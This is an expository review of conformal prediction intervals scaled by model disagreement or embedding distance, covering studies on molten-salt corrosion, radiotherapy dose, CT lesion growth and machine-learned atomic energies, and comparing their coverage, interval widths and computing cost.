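Molten chloride salts can carry or store heat in nuclear reactors and solar power plants, but they corrode metal. In *Data-Driven Modeling of Molten Chloride Corrosion Using Static Test Data*, Pathik (2026) collected 291 corrosion experiments from about 40 publications and predicted the corrosion rate from the alloy, the salt and the test conditions.

The point prediction was the average of four models based on decision trees, and the scalar u(x) was the standard deviation of their predictions. This resembles an ensemble spread, but the disagreement comes from different learning algorithms instead of different random starting weights. A neural network did much worse than the four-model average, with an R² of 0.54 against 0.81.

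Pathik divided the error by u(x) + β, where β was the median spread. Adding β is the remedy described earlier for near-zero scalars, and it also limits how much the interval widths can vary. An input on which all four models agree gets an interval half as wide as an input with median spread, and the spread must be three times the median to double the width.

The models predicted the logarithm of one plus the rate. To measure coverage, Pathik took each experiment's error from a model not trained on that experiment, used half of the errors for calibration and half for testing, and repeated the split 600 times. Coverage was close to the target at levels from 50% to 99%. In one test set, the 90% intervals contained 52 of 59 measured rates, or 88%, which is well within the variation expected by chance.

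The average half-width of the 90% intervals was 0.41 on the logarithmic scale. At that half-width, a predicted corrosion rate of 1 milligram per square centimetre per day has an interval from 0.33 to 2.0, and a predicted rate of 10 has an interval from 6.3 to 15.6, which is more than five times as wide. The widening of the plotted intervals at higher corrosion rates could therefore come from the logarithmic scale alone. Pathik also tested the unscaled score but doesn't say which score produced the reported figures or compare the interval widths from the two scores, so the study provides no evidence that disagreement made the intervals better.

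The four models can also make similar predictions for an experiment whose record lacks important information. The ratio of salt volume to metal surface affects the corrosion rate, but only 160 of the 291 records included it. Salt purity was the most influential input, yet Pathik had to score it from each publication's description of how researchers prepared the salt. Variation caused by such gaps is aleatoric for these models, and the spread of their predictions may not reflect it.

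Experiments from one publication often share a salt batch, a furnace and a procedure. Pathik describes dividing the records into folds but doesn't mention keeping each publication's records together. If the division was random, most test experiments came from publications that also supplied training data. The measured coverage would then apply to further experiments from the same laboratories, and coverage for a new laboratory could be lower.

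### Choosing what counts as one case

The same problem is more obvious in medicine, where one scan can contain millions of voxels. Voxels from one patient share the same anatomy and treatment plan, and often the same prediction error. Pooling the voxel errors from all the calibration patients would be the simplest approach for the radiation-dose intervals of Brodeur and colleagues, but the scores would not be independent.

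Suppose there are five calibration patients with a million voxels each, and every voxel in a patient has the same error. The 90% quantile of the five million pooled errors is the error of the worst patient. A sixth patient has a one-in-six chance of a larger error, so coverage is 83% instead of 90%, and adding more voxels doesn't change it. Counted by patient instead of by voxel, the calibration set is too small for a finite 90% interval.

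In real scans, voxel errors within a patient are only partly correlated, but the number of patients still limits how precise an average over voxels can be. If the errors of any two voxels in the same patient have a correlation of 0.1, an average over 50 patients is no more precise than one over 500 independent voxels, however detailed the scans are.

Calibrating each voxel position separately across patients would restore exchangeability but make little anatomical sense. The same position may lie inside one patient's head and outside another patient's body. The single score per patient that Brodeur and colleagues used instead had two versions:

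- **The largest voxel score.** The resulting 90% intervals contain the true dose at every voxel for at least 90% of new patients.
- **The 90th percentile of the voxel scores.** For at least 90% of new patients, the intervals contain the true dose in at least 90% of the voxels.

In both cases, if the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, their scores are too, so the rank argument applies without any assumption about the voxels. The second guarantee is weaker but still applies to individual patients, whereas coverage averaged over all voxels and patients could be 90% even if the intervals failed completely for one patient in ten.

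### Radiation dose

Brodeur and colleagues tested both scores on public data from 340 head-and-neck cancer patients. They used 200 patients for training and 40 for validation, and randomly split the other 100 into equal calibration and test sets 25 times. The point prediction was the mean of 16 separately trained networks, and u(x) was their standard deviation at each voxel. With 16 networks, the sampling error of this standard deviation is about 18%, which widens 90% intervals by only about 5%, according to the earlier calculation.

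The average error was 2.5 gray (the unit of radiation dose), and the main tumour target had a prescribed dose of 70 gray. Each pair in the table gives the median full width of the intervals in gray, first without scaling and then with ensemble scaling. The study limited all intervals to the range from 0 to 80 gray, so even the unscaled widths vary somewhat between regions.

| Patient score | Calibration | Organs at risk | Tumour targets | Rest of the body |
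|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest voxel score | whole body | 56.1 and 80.0 | 45.5 and 50.4 | 43.9 and 69.0 |
| Largest voxel score | each region separately | 36.5 and 40.0 | 24.8 and 23.3 | 43.9 and 55.0 |
| 90th percentile | whole body | 17.9 and 15.5 | 17.9 and 8.6 | 17.7 and 12.2 |
| 90th percentile | each region separately | 15.4 and 14.6 | 8.6 and 8.1 | 19.2 and 12.6 |

Coverage, measured for the event that each score guarantees, was between 89% and 91% in every case. It typically varied by about five percentage points between splits, as expected with 50 calibration and 50 test patients. If a hospital calibrated once on 50 patients, its long-run coverage would differ from 90% by about four percentage points in either direction.

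Brodeur and colleagues scaled the error at each voxel by dividing it by the spread of the 16 networks' predictions. This made the intervals worse when the score was the largest scaled error in the body, because a single voxel where the networks agree on a wrong dose produces an enormous score, which widens the intervals everywhere. In the organs at risk, the median interval reached the full 80 gray, so it ruled out no dose. Adding a constant to the spread, as Pathik did, would limit the effect of such voxels.

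When the score was the 90th percentile, which ignores the worst tenth of voxels, scaling by the ensemble spread reduced the median interval width in every region. In the tumour targets, it halved the width to 8.6 gray when the whole body shared one calibration. Calibrating the targets separately gave the same width without scaling, and adding scaling then reduced it only to 8.1 gray. Scaling helped most in the rest of the body, where it reduced the median width by a third even with separate calibration. That region contains many kinds of tissue and a wide range of errors, so a constant width suits it poorly.

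These are median widths, which can make scaling look better than mean widths would. A few very wide intervals raise the mean but not the median, and only scaled intervals can include such outliers.

Scaling also made voxel coverage more even. Under whole-body calibration with the 90th percentile, the constant-width intervals contained 99.1% of target voxels and 93.5% of voxels in the rest of the body, while the scaled intervals contained 95.5% and 93.5%. The averages exceed 90% because most patients must individually reach at least 90%.

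Intervals of 8 to 15 gray may still be too wide for planning. They are wide partly because a patient can have several acceptable treatment plans. For example, a doctor may sacrifice one of the two parotid (salivary) glands to spare the other. Either gland could receive the high dose, so both need intervals that run from low to high doses. Together, those intervals also allow a plan that gives both glands a high dose, which no doctor would choose. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that future methods should account for how the doses at different voxels depend on each other, and should target clinically important properties of the whole plan.

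Small shifts in position cause a similar problem. Near the edge of a tumour the dose falls steeply, so two plans that differ by a few millimetres can have very different doses at the same voxel. A large voxel error there isn't necessarily clinically important.

### Changes in lesion size

Kong (2026), in *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration*, predicted the change in the logarithm of a lesion's volume between its fourth and fifth CT scans. The data came from 205 lesions in 129 patients, with each lesion measured on five scans. Kong estimated each volume from the lesion's longest diameter and the diameter at right angles to it.

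Some patients had more than one lesion, so Kong kept all of a patient's lesions in the same part of the data. Kong used 84 patients for model development, 19 for calibration and 26 for testing. The calibration patients had 27 lesions in total, but each patient contributed only one score, the largest among that patient's lesions. The same rule gave very wide intervals for radiation dose, but it has much less effect here because the average patient had fewer than two lesions.

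The study compared several methods, including 50 dropout passes and an ensemble of five networks. In both, each network also predicted the noise, and u(x) combined the noise with the disagreement among the passes or networks. Before calibration, their 95% intervals were too wide, unlike most of the earlier raw dropout intervals, which left out the noise.

Conformal calibration generally gave coverage near or above the target, but with wider intervals. With only 19 calibration patients, a 95% interval has to use the largest of the 19 scores, so a single unusual patient sets the width for everyone. Long-run coverage averages 95% over possible calibration sets, but about one set in seven would give less than 90%.

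Kong's formula uses the largest available score whenever the correct rank is higher than the number of calibration patients. This never happens at the 80%, 90% and 95% levels in the study. But a user who asked for 99% intervals would get finite intervals with only 95% coverage guaranteed, when the correct interval is infinite.

The test set is too small to check coverage closely. It contains 38 lesions, so each miss changes the measured coverage by 2.6 percentage points. Kong repeated the training with ten random seeds but rightly doesn't count the results as 380 independent tests, because every run uses the same 26 patients.

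The predictions were not very precise. Their root mean square error on the logarithmic scale was 0.47 with one earlier scan, 0.43 with two and 0.45 with three or four. If the errors were normal, an error of 0.45 would require 95% intervals from about 1/2.4 to 2.4 times the predicted value. The data did not consistently include scan dates, so the networks received the order of the scans but not the time between them. A lesion may change much more in a year than in a month, and neither dropout nor an ensemble can recover the missing times.

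### Energies in atomic simulations

Simulating how atoms move requires knowing the energy of each arrangement of atoms. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate energies but are slow, so researchers train neural networks to approximate them. *Robust and Scalable Uncertainty Estimation with Conformal Prediction for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Hu, Musielewicz and colleagues, 2022) compares ways to calculate prediction intervals for the networks' energy estimates.

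Their conformal method scales its prediction intervals by a distance instead of a perturbation. The network turns each arrangement into a list of numbers in its last hidden layer. The scalar u(x) is the average distance from that list to the lists of the nearest training examples, usually ten. The nearest-neighbour scores of Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman use the same idea, but here the network determines which arrangements count as similar.

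They compared this with an ensemble of four networks of different shapes and with four separately trained dropout networks. They tested both spreads only without calibration, on QM9, a collection of about 130,000 small molecules. The available results are enough to estimate the effect of calibration. For example, the ensemble's errors were smaller than u(x) in 55% of cases and smaller than 2u(x) in 83%, so the multiplier for 65% coverage must lie between 1 and 2. The last column of the table assumes that coverage rises linearly between those two points. Energies are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV).

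| Source of u(x) | Average u(x) | Errors below u(x) | Errors below 2u(x) | Half-width at 65% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 31 | 55% | 83% | about 42 (estimated) |
| Dropout networks | 64 | 50% | 77% | about 99 (estimated) |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | not an energy | – | – | 44 (measured) |

By this estimate, a calibrated ensemble would have done about as well as the distance, and dropout much worse. Part of the ensemble's result may come from more accurate predictions. The comparison didn't include a constant-width interval, so it isn't clear how much any of the scalars helped.

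The ensemble's small size also partly explains its poor raw coverage. Even if the true spread matched normally distributed errors exactly, a standard deviation estimated from four networks would cover only 61% of cases at one standard deviation and 86% at two, instead of 68% and 95%. Sampling error alone could therefore account for more than half of the shortfall. As calculated earlier, this error widens intervals most at high confidence levels. At the 95% level, the distance-based intervals had an average half-width of 100 meV, and a four-network ensemble would probably need wider intervals.

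The conformal intervals had close to the requested coverage on all data sets when the calibration and test cases came from the same source. Coverage was typically off by about five percentage points with only 54 calibration molecules, and by about one point when a tenth of the held-out molecules were used for calibration. Both errors are close to what the Beta distribution predicts.

Hu and colleagues trained and calibrated a network on molecules without fluorine, then tested it on molecules that contained fluorine. Only 26% of the true energies fell inside the 90% intervals. The average distance rose from 3.8 to 13.9, which made the intervals almost four times as wide, but the errors grew much more. A large distance was still a good warning sign, and a cutoff based on the calibration distances clearly separated most of the fluorine molecules from the familiar ones.

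Another of their data sets contains 211,000 arrangements from a simulation of a single aspirin molecule. Arrangements close in time are nearly identical, so it is again unclear what counts as one case, and a random split puts near-copies of the test cases into the training and calibration sets. The intervals can have the right coverage for other moments in the same simulation, but this doesn't establish coverage for a simulation at another temperature or of another molecule.

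### Computing cost

Calibration takes little computation, since it requires only one prediction per calibration case and a sort of the scores. Almost all the extra computation goes into u(x). The table lists what each study needed beyond one trained model and one prediction.

| Study | Extra training | Extra work for each new case |
|---|---|---|
| Potency, Cortés-Ciriano and Bender | none | 99 more passes |
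| Corrosion, Pathik | three more small models | three more predictions |
| Dose, Brodeur and colleagues | 15 more 3D networks | 15 more passes |
| Lesion size, Kong, with dropout | none | 49 more passes |
| Lesion size, Kong, with an ensemble | four more small networks | four more passes |
| Atomic energies, Hu and colleagues | none | a search for the nearest training examples |

The extra computation hardly matters for a small network. Kong's networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, so training five of them is easy. Pathik needed the four models for the point prediction anyway, so measuring their disagreement required no extra training.

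Training several copies of a large network can take too much computing time for an ensemble to be practical. GemNet-OC, one of the models Hu and colleagues used, took about 11,000 GPU hours to train on 134 million arrangements of atoms. An ensemble of five would require about 44,000 more, whereas preparing the distance search took only minutes.

Once training is over, the distance search can be slower than an ensemble or dropout. For GemNet-OC, it took 378 milliseconds per arrangement, about as long as seven passes through the network. An ensemble of five would need only four extra passes, while 100 dropout passes would take more than five seconds. For a smaller network trained on a million arrangements, the search took 106 milliseconds, or about 150 passes, so 100 dropout passes would have been slightly faster. Most of the time for that network goes into preparing the input, which is done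 only once regardless of the number of passes.

The search time also depends on the size of the last hidden layer. On QM9, the search took nearly as long as two passes when the layer had 64 numbers per molecule, but only about 1% of the time of one pass when it had eight. The smallest layer made the predictions slightly less accurate.
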